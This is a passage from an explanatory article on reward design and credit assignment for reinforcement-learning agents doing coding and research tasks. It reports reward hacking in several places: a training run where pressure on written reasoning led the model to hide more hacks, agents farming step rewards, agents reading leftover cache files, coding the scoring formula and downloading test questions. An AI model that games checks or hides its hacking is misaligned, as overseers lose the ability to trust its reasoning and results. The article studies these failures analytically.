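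An agent trained with MONA can still deceive the overseer with a single action, and it won't learn a good strategy whose value the overseer fails to see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend the method for today's systems, because they consider the risks still limited. MONA also needs the overseer's approval for every step, however long the episode is. It requires these dense rewards for safety, not to speed up learning.

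### Penalising written reasoning

Process reward models often score a model's written reasoning, which people also read to check for misbehaviour. Scoring this reasoning can make it less candid. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any released model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning.

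During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

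If the 26% rise means 26% more hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks rose from 11 to about 46, while those the model admitted to fell only from 89 to about 80, so the pressure did little to discourage hacking but led the model to hide much more of it.

One small run isn't enough to show how often this happens. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes earlier results as inconsistent, with reasoning becoming harder to monitor in some experiments but not in others. The risk is greatest when the judge penalizes mentioning an act that still earns reward. A developer can reduce it by scoring an agent's commands and edits but not the reasoning between them.

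## Rewards for long coding tasks

Commands and edits are easier to score than written reasoning because a computer can run them. But much of fixing a bug is finding things out, and a computer can't check whether the agent learned anything useful from one search or one opened file.

### One bug fix, turn by turn

Suppose a user reports that a program for splitting restaurant bills divides 100 cents among three people as 33, 33 and 33, losing a cent. A coding agent fixes the bug in ten turns, and hidden tests then determine the final reward.

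| Turn | What the agent does | What a computer can check | Changes the patch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the code for "split" | The command ran | No |
| 2 | Reads the billing file | The command ran | No |
| 3 | Writes a script that splits 100 cents and adds up the shares | The script prints 99, as reported | No |
| 4 | Edits the rounding but leaves out a bracket | The code doesn't parse | Yes |
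| 5 | Adds the bracket | The code parses | Yes |
| 6 | Reruns the script | The script prints 100 | No |
| 7 | Runs the project's own tests | A test of refunds fails | No |
| 8 | Changes the refund code to match | The code parses | Yes |
| 9 | Reruns the tests | All of them pass | No |
| 10 | Submits the patch | The hidden tests pass | No |

The hidden tests check only the patch, which the agent changed in three of the ten turns. The other seven turns mattered only through their effect on the patch. Turn 7 was among the most useful because it uncovered the refund problem, yet it would have counted as a failure under a reward for passing tests.

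A developer who has a reference fix can also check whether the agent opened the right file in turn 2. But *Rewards*, a short glossary entry, warns that an agent rewarded for that step may learn to open files instead of fixing bugs.

### How code differs from chess

Coding agents can get feedback on a mistake right away, while the rules of chess don't identify a blunder when a player makes it. A compiler reports a missing bracket immediately, and the agent can use the message to correct itself even if it earns no reward. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, saves an agent's files and memory in the middle of a rollout so that training can resume after an interruption. A developer could also use these saved copies as starting points for VinePPO's continuations.

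Chess is easier than coding in other ways. Every game uses the same board and rules, while every repository has its own files and conventions. A computer can simulate a chess move almost instantly, but a coding agent may wait several minutes for one command to install a package or run tests. Coding also has no self-play to keep the tasks hard enough as the model improves. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one way to make new tasks, in which an agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model in training has to rebuild it and pass the original tests.

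Tests also measure success less reliably than the rules of chess do. If tests fail at random one time in 20, then 40% of groups of ten correct attempts at a bug will include at least one failure. When exactly one attempt fails, GRPO gives every token of that correct attempt an advantage of −3. For *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues at the cloud company Nebius ran each task's tests 50 times and dropped any task with inconsistent results.

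A model can also pass without doing the intended work. While rebuilding deleted features, Composer 2.5 found a function's signature in a leftover cache file, and in another task it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a library's interface.

### How partial credit can favour the wrong patch

The simplest reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. A common alternative is the share of tests that pass, which distinguishes between failed attempts but can rank them badly. Suppose the bill-splitting program has 20 tests, and before the fix, 16 passed and four failed because of the bug.

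| Patch | Old tests passed | Bug tests passed | All tests pass | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| A: corrects the rounding, but breaks refunds | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0.70 |
| B: adds a special case for the bill in the report | 16 | 2 | 0 | 0.90 |
| C: corrects the rounding and the refunds | 16 | 4 | 1 | 1.00 |

Patch A is one edit away from the complete fix, while patch B leaves the fault in place. But if a group contains only A, B and an attempt that changed nothing, GRPO gives B's tokens an advantage of +1.22 and A's tokens −1.22, including the tokens of A's correct diagnosis.

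Patch C still earns the most, so an agent that could always write it would have no reason to write B. But if an agent that tries to correct the rounding writes C 40% of the time and A otherwise, its average reward is 0.82, while always writing B earns 0.90 and never fixes the bug. Counting only the four bug tests would make trying to correct the rounding earn more than writing B, but it would also give full marks to A, which breaks refunds.

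Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, compared an all-or-nothing reward with one based on the share of tests passed. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 90 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real programming tasks, and tested it on 25 others. The model scored 4% before training, 4.2% after training with the all-or-nothing reward and 22% with the reward based on the share of tests passed. They conclude that fine-grained rewards are essential for complex tasks.

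The evidence is weaker than it appears because the score is the share of tests passed, which is also what one of the models was rewarded for. That model could have gained 18 points without completely fixing any more bugs. The all-or-nothing reward also had little chance of working, because a model that passes 4% of the tests on average can fully solve at most 4% of the tasks. Most groups of attempts would have contained no success.

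Another of their experiments counts against the idea that longer episodes need denser rewards. With a limit of 10 tool calls per attempt, training did not raise the score above 3%. With a limit of 40 and more room for text, the trained model scored 22%. Each attempt still had a single reward, so the longer episodes had fewer rewards per tool call but produced a better agent. The shorter limit probably left too little room to solve the tasks.

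Wang and Ammanabrolu also used other language models to write tests for the reward. This raised the score to only 7.2% with one model and 9.3% with another, so more detailed feedback helped much less when the tests were less reliable.

### Milestones and gates

A developer can instead reward milestones, such as reproducing the bug or writing an edit that parses. How much this helps depends partly on the learning algorithm. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a 7-billion-parameter model that initially succeeded 29% of the time in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. RLOO, like GRPO, has no value network.

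| Average steps per reward | Success with PPO | Success with RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | 41% | 35% |
| 2.9 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.2 | 58% | 55% |

PPO training produced no improvement when rewards were given at the intermediate density. The two denser schemes may also have rewarded different things, so density alone may not explain the results.

An agent can collect rewards for milestones without finishing the task, like the bicycle that rode in circles. A developer can prevent this with a gate, a condition the agent must meet before it receives the intermediate rewards. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) call their version Gated Reward Accumulation in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*.

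They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in at most 15 turns. A working patch earned 10, a patch that failed the tests earned 0, an empty patch earned −1, and never submitting earned −2. Each turn could also earn up to 0.4 for correct formatting, a command that ran, and the choice of tool. With the gate, the agent received these step rewards only if it submitted a patch that changed something. If the rewards are simply added up, four possible attempts score as follows:

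| Attempt | Final reward | Step rewards | Total without gate | Total with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for 15 turns and never submits | −2 | 6.0 | 4.0 | −2 |
| Submits an empty patch on the first turn | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −1 |
| Submits a wrong patch after 8 turns | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Fixes the bug in 8 turns | 10 | 3.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |

Without the gate, endless searching beats an honest attempt that fails, and the model almost never succeeded. It learned to repeat a search command until its turns ran out. Sun and colleagues report these results on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 bugs:

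| Training | Submitted | Changed the code, then submitted | Fixed the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 47.6% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| Without gate, 100 steps | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| With gate, 75 steps | 93.8% | 22.4% | 0.2% |
| With gate, 100 steps | 80.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |

The first column, which Sun and colleagues call the completion rate, counts submissions whether or not they fix the bug. After 75 steps with the gate, about 71% of attempts ended with an empty patch. The final reward alone can explain this, because submitting an empty patch scores one point more than running out of turns. The gate prevented the collapse, but the model still fixed only one bug in 500.

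This gate opens for any change to the code, so a wrong patch after 15 turns gets more reward than the same patch after eight. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, recommends a stricter gate that rewards intermediate steps only if the whole task succeeds. It also notes that if every attempt fails, this gate removes every step reward and the model has nothing to learn from. A strict gate therefore helps an agent that sometimes succeeds find better routes, but doesn't help an agent reach its first success.

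### What developers have reported

Some of the best-documented coding agents learned mainly from a final reward. Golubev and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which fixed 11% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified and often failed because it wrote badly formatted commands. Training it to imitate its own successful attempts raised the score to 20%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 39%. For the reinforcement learning, they used a variant of GRPO with ten attempts at each bug. The reward depended on whether the tests passed, with a penalty for taking too many turns.

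The penalty starts at a set number of turns and reaches 1 at the limit, so a success on the last possible turn scores no more than a quick failure. When every attempt in a group fails, the penalty can still give them different scores, but only by length, and it doesn't show which turn went wrong.

This success with a final reward counts against the claim that such long episodes need intermediate rewards. Each attempt could fill a context of 65,000 tokens in the first stage and 131,000 in the second. The starting pass rate probably explains why the final reward worked here but not in Wang and Ammanabrolu's experiment. After the imitation stage, the model could fix 43% of the test bugs at least once in ten attempts. Golubev and colleagues also removed training tasks that the model never solved or solved about two-thirds of the time.

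It is less clear whether training on longer episodes helped. After the second stage, which doubled the number of turns allowed, the score rose from 35.7% to 39.0%, but the model was also allowed a longer context on the second test. On two sets of newer bugs, its score went from 36.5% to 35.0% and from 31.2% to 31.7%, changes well within the margin of error. Golubev and colleagues still consider one signal spread over thousands of tokens noisy and inefficient, and suggest partial test rewards or a value network as remedies.

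Cursor's Composer 2 works on tasks too long for its context by summarising its progress and continuing from the summary. An episode can contain several summaries, and every token in the episode, including those in the summaries, gets the same final reward. If a summary loses an important detail and the attempt fails, training makes that summary less likely. Cursor also adds rewards for coding style and communication, and a length penalty that grows more slowly as attempts get longer.

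GRPO can magnify the effect of these small extra rewards. Suppose four attempts all pass, and length penalties reduce their rewards to 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.98. Dividing by the standard deviation would give them advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if two had passed and two had failed. Cursor therefore leaves out the division.

When it trained Composer 2.5, Cursor considered credit assignment a growing problem because rollouts could reach hundreds of thousands of tokens. One call to a nonexistent tool, among hundreds of valid calls, hardly affects the final reward. Cursor therefore kept the reward for the whole rollout and added self-distillation on the faulty turn alone, using a hint such as a list of the available tools. It also used hints for other local faults such as poor style, which tests often miss. Cursor doesn't quantify how much the hints contributed.

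Other developers report gains from similar training. Zhipu used outcome supervision and repeated self-distillation for the agents in GLM-4.5. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a move to asynchronous training on long interactions. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, trained the two models described in *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) and *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) from versions of Moonshot's Kimi that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning.

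| Trained model | Starting model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius's agent | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | SWE-bench Verified | 11.4% | 39.0% |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | CursorBench | 36.0% | 61.3% |
| SWE-1.7 | Kimi K2.7 Code | FrontierCode | 30.1% | 42.3% |
| SWE-2 | Kimi K3 | FrontierCode | 44.2% | 50.0% |

Part of Composer 2's gain comes from further pretraining on code rather than reinforcement learning. None of these comparisons changes only the reward, so they show that training that includes final rewards can succeed on episodes this long, but not that denser rewards would have done worse.

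### When one rollout takes hours

Long episodes also slow training in a way that better credit assignment can't fix. In synchronous training, which Golubev and colleagues used, the model can't update until every rollout in the batch has finished. Suppose a batch runs 1,000 rollouts in parallel, and 95% take half an hour but 5% take four hours. Every update then takes four hours, although the average rollout takes about 40 minutes. The computers running the rollouts are idle 83% of the time, and 100 updates take almost 17 days.

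More computers would allow larger batches, but they wouldn't make the slowest rollout finish sooner. Asynchronous training starts new rollouts as soon as old ones finish and updates the model on the finished ones. In the example, this could reduce the time for 100 updates to about three days. But the model would change about six times during a four-hour rollout, so much of the rollout would be generated by outdated versions of the model. Cursor reduces this problem by loading new weights into the model while a rollout is running.

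Engineering can recover some of the lost time. Cursor balances work across processes because one rollout may install a package while another finishes quickly, according to AI Engineer's summary of a talk about Composer. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports that rollouts often take tens or hundreds of turns and that training steps became six times faster in three months. *SWE-1.7* describes training on clusters across three continents.

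Developers can also build a curriculum by starting with short time limits. *KLong* (2026) trains an agent for very long tasks by first having it imitate pieces of long attempts, then extending the time limit in stages during reinforcement learning.

Coding agents already work through much longer episodes outside training. In *From Memory to Guide* (2026), 78 runs of a coding agent took an average of 4.3 hours, and the longest took over 12. If each update had to wait for a 12-hour run, 100 updates would take 50 days. Intermediate rewards, such as a separate score for each hour of work, could let the learner update before the project is finished.

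### Lambert's doubts about much longer episodes

In mid-2025, the researcher Nathan Lambert considered in his newsletter Interconnects whether final rewards would work for much longer tasks. In *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, he wrote that training then used 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer and that the proposed next stage would use 1 million to 100 million. At 100 tokens a second, a model would take about three hours to write a million tokens and over 11 days to write 100 million, not counting the time its commands take to run.

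One reason for optimism is that simple methods have worked before. In mathematics and coding, final rewards scaled better than the process reward models researchers had expected to need. For longer episodes, Lambert thinks the algorithms would have to spread the credit for one result usefully over millions of tokens and learn from rollouts by outdated versions of the model. He considers the first problem harder, partly because a sparse reward leaves more room for undesirable changes in the intermediate steps that are hard to notice.

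Lambert is slightly pessimistic because reinforcement learning usually needs many attempts at similar problems, and the hardest tasks allow the fewest. He also doubts that existing products learned from complete long tasks. OpenAI said that it trained Deep Research, an agent that writes reports from web searches, on browsing and programming tasks with the methods behind its o1 model. Lambert infers that training made the model more reliable at the separate parts of a long task, and that prompting and longer running times enabled it to complete the whole task. This is a guess from a short public description, though it fits the finding that training on chains of four mathematics problems helped with chains of five.

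Composer 2 is evidence against the strongest version of this doubt. Its training gives one final reward to a chain of model calls within a single episode, and Cursor reports that the model's average score and its best score over several attempts rose during reinforcement learning. But rollouts of hundreds of thousands of tokens are still shorter than those Lambert asked about, and Cursor added local feedback as rollouts got longer.

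Lambert also expects rewards to move back towards human preferences, because many coding tasks have several working solutions and people have to decide which is best. Running tests, however often, doesn't show which one to prefer.

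## Rewards for research tasks

A coding agent has tests to run, but a research project can take weeks to produce a result, and experts may then disagree about its value. Peer review is too inconsistent to make a good reward. The result can also be a poor guide to whether the researcher chose well. Suppose two explanations for a fault in a model are equally likely, and a two-day experiment can tell them apart. Running the experiment is sensible whichever explanation turns out to be right, but a learner rewarded for fixing the fault might receive the reward in only one of the two cases.

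How much the frequency of reward matters depends on what the research project has to deliver. Some goals take many steps to reach but are easy to check, such as finding a sequence of moves that settles a mathematical question. Machine-learning engineering usually aims to improve a numerical score. Other research produces a report or plan that somebody has to judge.

### A remote goal that is easy to check

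According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 settled the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, in July 2026, and mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning. But quick verification doesn't help a learner that never reaches the goal.

Shehper, Medina-Mardones and colleagues (2024), in *What makes math problems hard for reinforcement learning*, studied this difficulty using the 1965 Andrews–Curtis conjecture. Each problem is a pair of words made of the letters $x$ and $y$ and their inverses, and a letter cancels with its inverse when they are adjacent. A move multiplies one word by the other word or the other word's inverse, or puts a letter in front of a word and that letter's inverse behind it. The goal is to reduce the pair to single letters. From the pair $(xy,\ y)$ this takes one move, because multiplying the first word by the inverse of the second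 gives $xyy^{-1} = x$. According to the conjecture, the goal is reachable from every pair that describes the trivial group, which has only one element.

Each step allows 12 possible moves, so there are over $10^{21}$ sequences of 20 moves. Some solutions must be far longer. Sergei Gukov, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that a single path could take millions or even billions of steps.

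The agent received a reward of 1,000 for reaching the goal. Every other move carried a penalty equal to the combined length of the two words, up to a maximum of 10. Although the agent received feedback after every move, that feedback carried little information, since the penalty was the same for every move that left the pair longer than 10 letters. Without the cap, the penalty would have discouraged moves that lengthen the words, which some solutions need. Shehper and colleagues considered good intermediate rewards hard to design for this problem.

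One study tested several methods on 1,190 problems from a family of possible counterexamples. Greedy search always explores the shortest pair it has found so far.

| Method | Maximum moves per episode | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | No fixed limit | 278 |
| Greedy search | No fixed limit | 533 |
| PPO | 200 | 431 |
| PPO | 400 | 402 |
| PPO | 2,000 | 219 |

The run with 2,000 moves was still improving when it ended, so its low score shows that long episodes slow training, but not how well the agent would eventually have done. Another agent, whose limit rose in stages from 200 to 1,200 moves, solved two problems that greedy search had missed, with paths of 205 and 1,085 moves. Shehper and colleagues shortened these paths to 195 and 381 moves by removing moves that achieved nothing. The combined length of the words grew from 17 to 29 in one problem and from 19 to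 30 in the other before it shrank, so the penalty gave the agent no guidance for much of each path.

A follow-up, *The Two-Hump Problem* (Fagan, Tarquini and colleagues, 2026), shortened the episodes instead of adding rewards. It let the agent insert one word into the other at any point where letters cancel, which combines many elementary moves into one. With these moves and a network designed for them, PPO solved up to 591 problems, compared with 457 for the earlier PPO agents. The reward was almost unchanged, and episodes ended after 96 moves.

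Greedy search with the new moves solved 640 problems, including all those that PPO solved, though PPO usually found shorter paths. It solved 604 of them within 10,000 search steps and the other 36 within a million. Allowing ten million steps added none. This left few problems of intermediate difficulty for a curriculum, between the easy and the apparently impossible. Fagan and colleagues therefore made new ones by disguising problems they could already solve, and training on extra problems raised PPO's best result to 610. The 550 problems that greedy search had failed to solve remained unsolved.

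An easy check also requires a record of the moves. Shehper and colleagues stated that four hard problems could be turned into AK(3), the shortest potential counterexample to the Andrews-Curtis conjecture, but published no moves. *Machine-checkable equivalence certificates at the length-14 Andrews-Curtis frontier* (Carreras, 2026) gives paths of 22 and 101 elementary moves for two of them, and a small program can check each path in under a second. Whether AK(3) is a counterexample was still unknown in July 2026.

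### A number to improve

In machine-learning engineering, an agent writes a program that trains a model, and the model's score on test data can serve as the reward. With this reward alone, a program that fails at the last step scores no better than one that never loads its data. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2025) therefore gives partial credit of 0.1 for each of five stages: importing libraries, loading data, building a model, training it and running it on the test data.

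| What the program does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fails to import its libraries | −10 |
| Imports them but fails to load the data | −9.9 |
| Trains a model but fails to run it on the test data | −9.6 |
| Completes all five stages but saves the answers in the wrong place | −9.5 |
| Submits valid answers | Its test score, usually between −1 and 1 |

Partial credit distinguishes between failed programs, but completing every stage is worth far less than a valid submission. A frozen copy of the original model adds print statements to the program to record the stages, such as one that prints "loaded data" after the data loads. If the agent in training wrote these statements, it could learn to print the messages without doing the work.

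Yang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on each of 12 tasks from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. On eight tasks, its best programs beat those from larger models that were only prompted. On average, they scored 22% better than those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model by 2025. The small model could already produce a valid program for each task at least once in 128 attempts before this training.

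In a comparison on three tasks, average scores rose faster with partial credit. Without it, training runs more often failed to produce any valid program. Invalid programs counted as −10 in the average, so much of the gain may come from fewer crashes rather than better models. Another task was to pick out the phrase that conveys a tweet's mood. An agent trained on test scores alone used no machine learning for this task. It coded the scoring formula and used it to search the test input for a phrase.

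Experiments also take different amounts of time. In asynchronous training, a program that runs for a minute can return 60 results in the time an hour-long program returns one, so it has 60 times as much influence on the updates. On one task the agent settled on a simple model that trained in under a second, although slower ones did better. Yang and colleagues corrected for this imbalance by multiplying each update by the program's running time.

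Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, instead subtract from each action's reward the amount the agent would typically gain in the same time. If an agent typically gains 0.5 points an hour, an experiment that gains 0.2 points in six minutes gets a reward of 0.15, while one that gains 0.6 points in an hour gets 0.1. This suits a project that needs steady progress, but the slow experiment may be better for one that needs the best possible final model.

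Eric Jang's Go program also has a number to improve, its win rate. Jang says in *AutoGo*, the program's public code, that its main purpose is to study how to automate the researcher, and that he chose Go because data is easy to get and feedback is fast. According to a summary of Jang's *As Rocks May Think*, a coding agent writes each experiment as a script, runs it, saves the data and figures, and summarises the outcome in a report. It can then change the program's code and try again, whereas older tuning systems search only among settings that a person has listed. Jang's best model wins 77% of its games against a recent version of KataGo.

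The Go program learns from its games, but the agent running the experiments only reads their results and isn't trained on them. According to the introduction to Jang's interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, such agents implement experiments and tune settings well but struggle to choose the next question and to get out of dead ends. A question's value may become clear only after many experiments, so a good choice would be hard to reward, but this doesn't prove that poor credit assignment caused the weakness.

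An agent can also cheat to raise a numerical score. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark describes a benchmark in which agents train small language models. The best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, while human teams had reached 51.1% with the same models. Some agents downloaded the test questions and trained on them.

Agents have already outperformed human researchers on other problems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report this result for agents that proposed and tested ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

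### Rubrics for reports and plans

When the product is a report, there may be nothing to grade except the text. Developers often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a person or a language model applies. Here is a made-up rubric for a report on whether teenagers get better grades when school starts later:

| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the main studies on both sides | 4 | Yes | Yes |
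| Gives the size and uncertainty of the effects | 3 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the studies disagree | 2 | No | Yes |
| Cites sources that support its claims | 1 | No | Yes |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 7 |

Unlike a process reward model, this rubric gives only one reward, at the end. Its 11 possible totals can carry more information than a pass or fail, but adding up the points loses some of it, since the two reports get the same reward for different strengths. The weights also matter, because an agent that invents its sources loses only one of the ten points, which it could easily recover by covering more studies.

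*PaperBench*, which OpenAI released in 2025, shows how detailed a rubric can be. An agent has to reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper from scratch. For each of 20 papers, a rubric divides the work into smaller and smaller parts until each can be marked as done or not done. The rubrics contain 8,316 of these smallest parts, or about 416 per paper. Each covers whether the agent wrote the right code, whether the code ran, or whether the results match the paper. The score for a larger part is the weighted average of the scores for the parts below it. The papers' authors helped write the rubrics. A model grades the work, and OpenAI compared its marks with those of human experts. The best agent at the time scored 21%.

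*PaperBench* is a test rather than a training method, but its rubrics could give partial credit for work that would otherwise fail. This is possible because the research is already finished, so the authors know which steps it needed.

A fixed rubric is harder to write when nobody knows what a good answer will contain. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a model to write research reports, which are graded with rubrics that change during training. New criteria come from comparing the model's current reports. If one report includes an important study that the others missed, including that study can become a criterion. The model must also cite a source for each specific claim, which makes the claims easier to check. The 8-billion-parameter model matched or beat commercial research systems on tests of long reports. Language models also graded those tests, so the gains may partly reflect features that such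 graders score highly.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses rubrics to reward research plans. A language model extracts a research goal and a rubric from each of many published papers. The model in training writes a plan from the goal, and a frozen copy of the original model grades it with the rubric. The grader doesn't need to be more capable than the original model because the rubric lists what to look for. The instructions forbid the model in training to praise its own work or claim results from experiments it hasn't run, since either could mislead the grader.

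Human experts spent 225 hours checking the method on machine-learning goals. They preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's for 70% of the goals and approved 84% of the rubric items. This is better evidence than the grader's own scores, but the experts, like the grader, judged plans that nobody had carried out. Scoring the plan shortens the wait for a reward from weeks to minutes, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the experiments would have worked.

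### Tracing an answer back to its clues

Some research questions have a short answer that is hard to find. *ABSeeker* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the known answer to write a rubric for each step of the search. Before scoring, a language model searches the web from the answer back to the question and lists the clues that connect them. In one example the answer is the skincare brand CeraVe, and the clues include its ingredient ceramides, its purchase by L'Oréal, and the year L'Oréal's founder graduated.

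Every step starts with 1 point. It gains 0.8 for finding or verifying a clue and 0.4 for ruling out a wrong candidate, and loses 0.8 for dismissing a correct clue. The final answer adds or subtracts 1 point, and scores stay between 0 and 2. Four steps from one attempt at the CeraVe question scored as follows:

| Step | What the agent did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Linked ceramides to CeraVe | 1.8 |
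| 35 | Verified the purchase and the founder's graduation | 2.0 |
| 56 | Dropped CeraVe and returned to a wrong candidate | 0.2 |
| 64 | Submitted a wrong answer | 0 |

GRPO would have given all 64 steps the same credit. In the examples Lu and colleagues used for supervised training, nearly 10% of the steps in failed attempts scored above 1, and about 4% of the steps in successful attempts scored below 1.

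They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, once with these scores and once with ordinary GRPO. The step scores raised accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points on each of five benchmarks. On BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 37.3%. Four-fifths of the training questions took at least 100 turns, so the result extends the evidence for finer credit well beyond ALFWorld's 50 steps. But the step scores also use the clues, which ordinary GRPO never receives, so the gain may come from better information as well as from more frequent rewards.

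The method depends almost entirely on its step scores, because it discounts later rewards by 75% per step. A reward five steps away counts for only 0.1% of its value, so the final answer has almost no direct influence on the early search. The scorer also rates each step separately, and the rubric doesn't rule out rewarding an agent twice for verifying the same clue. Agents trained this way did search for longer, but they also became more accurate, so at least some of the extra steps were probably useful.

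### What a rubric leaves out

ABSeeker can reward an agent for ruling out a wrong candidate because the right answer is already known. In open research, nobody knows the answer in advance, so a grader can't trace back from it and may not be able to tell a useful negative result from wasted effort.

Rubrics taken from finished papers also leave out the most important choice, which is what problem to work on. The co-scientist model receives a goal that researchers had already thought worth pursuing, so its training can't teach it which problems to choose. If it proposes a better approach than the paper's, the rubric may not have a criterion for it.

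A developer could try to reward an experiment for what it rules out. In the example of two equally likely explanations, a decisive experiment provides one bit of information, so it would earn the same reward whichever explanation turns out to be right. But someone has to estimate beforehand how likely each explanation is. If the agent supplies those estimates, it can earn more by overstating its uncertainty and running experiments whose results it can already predict.
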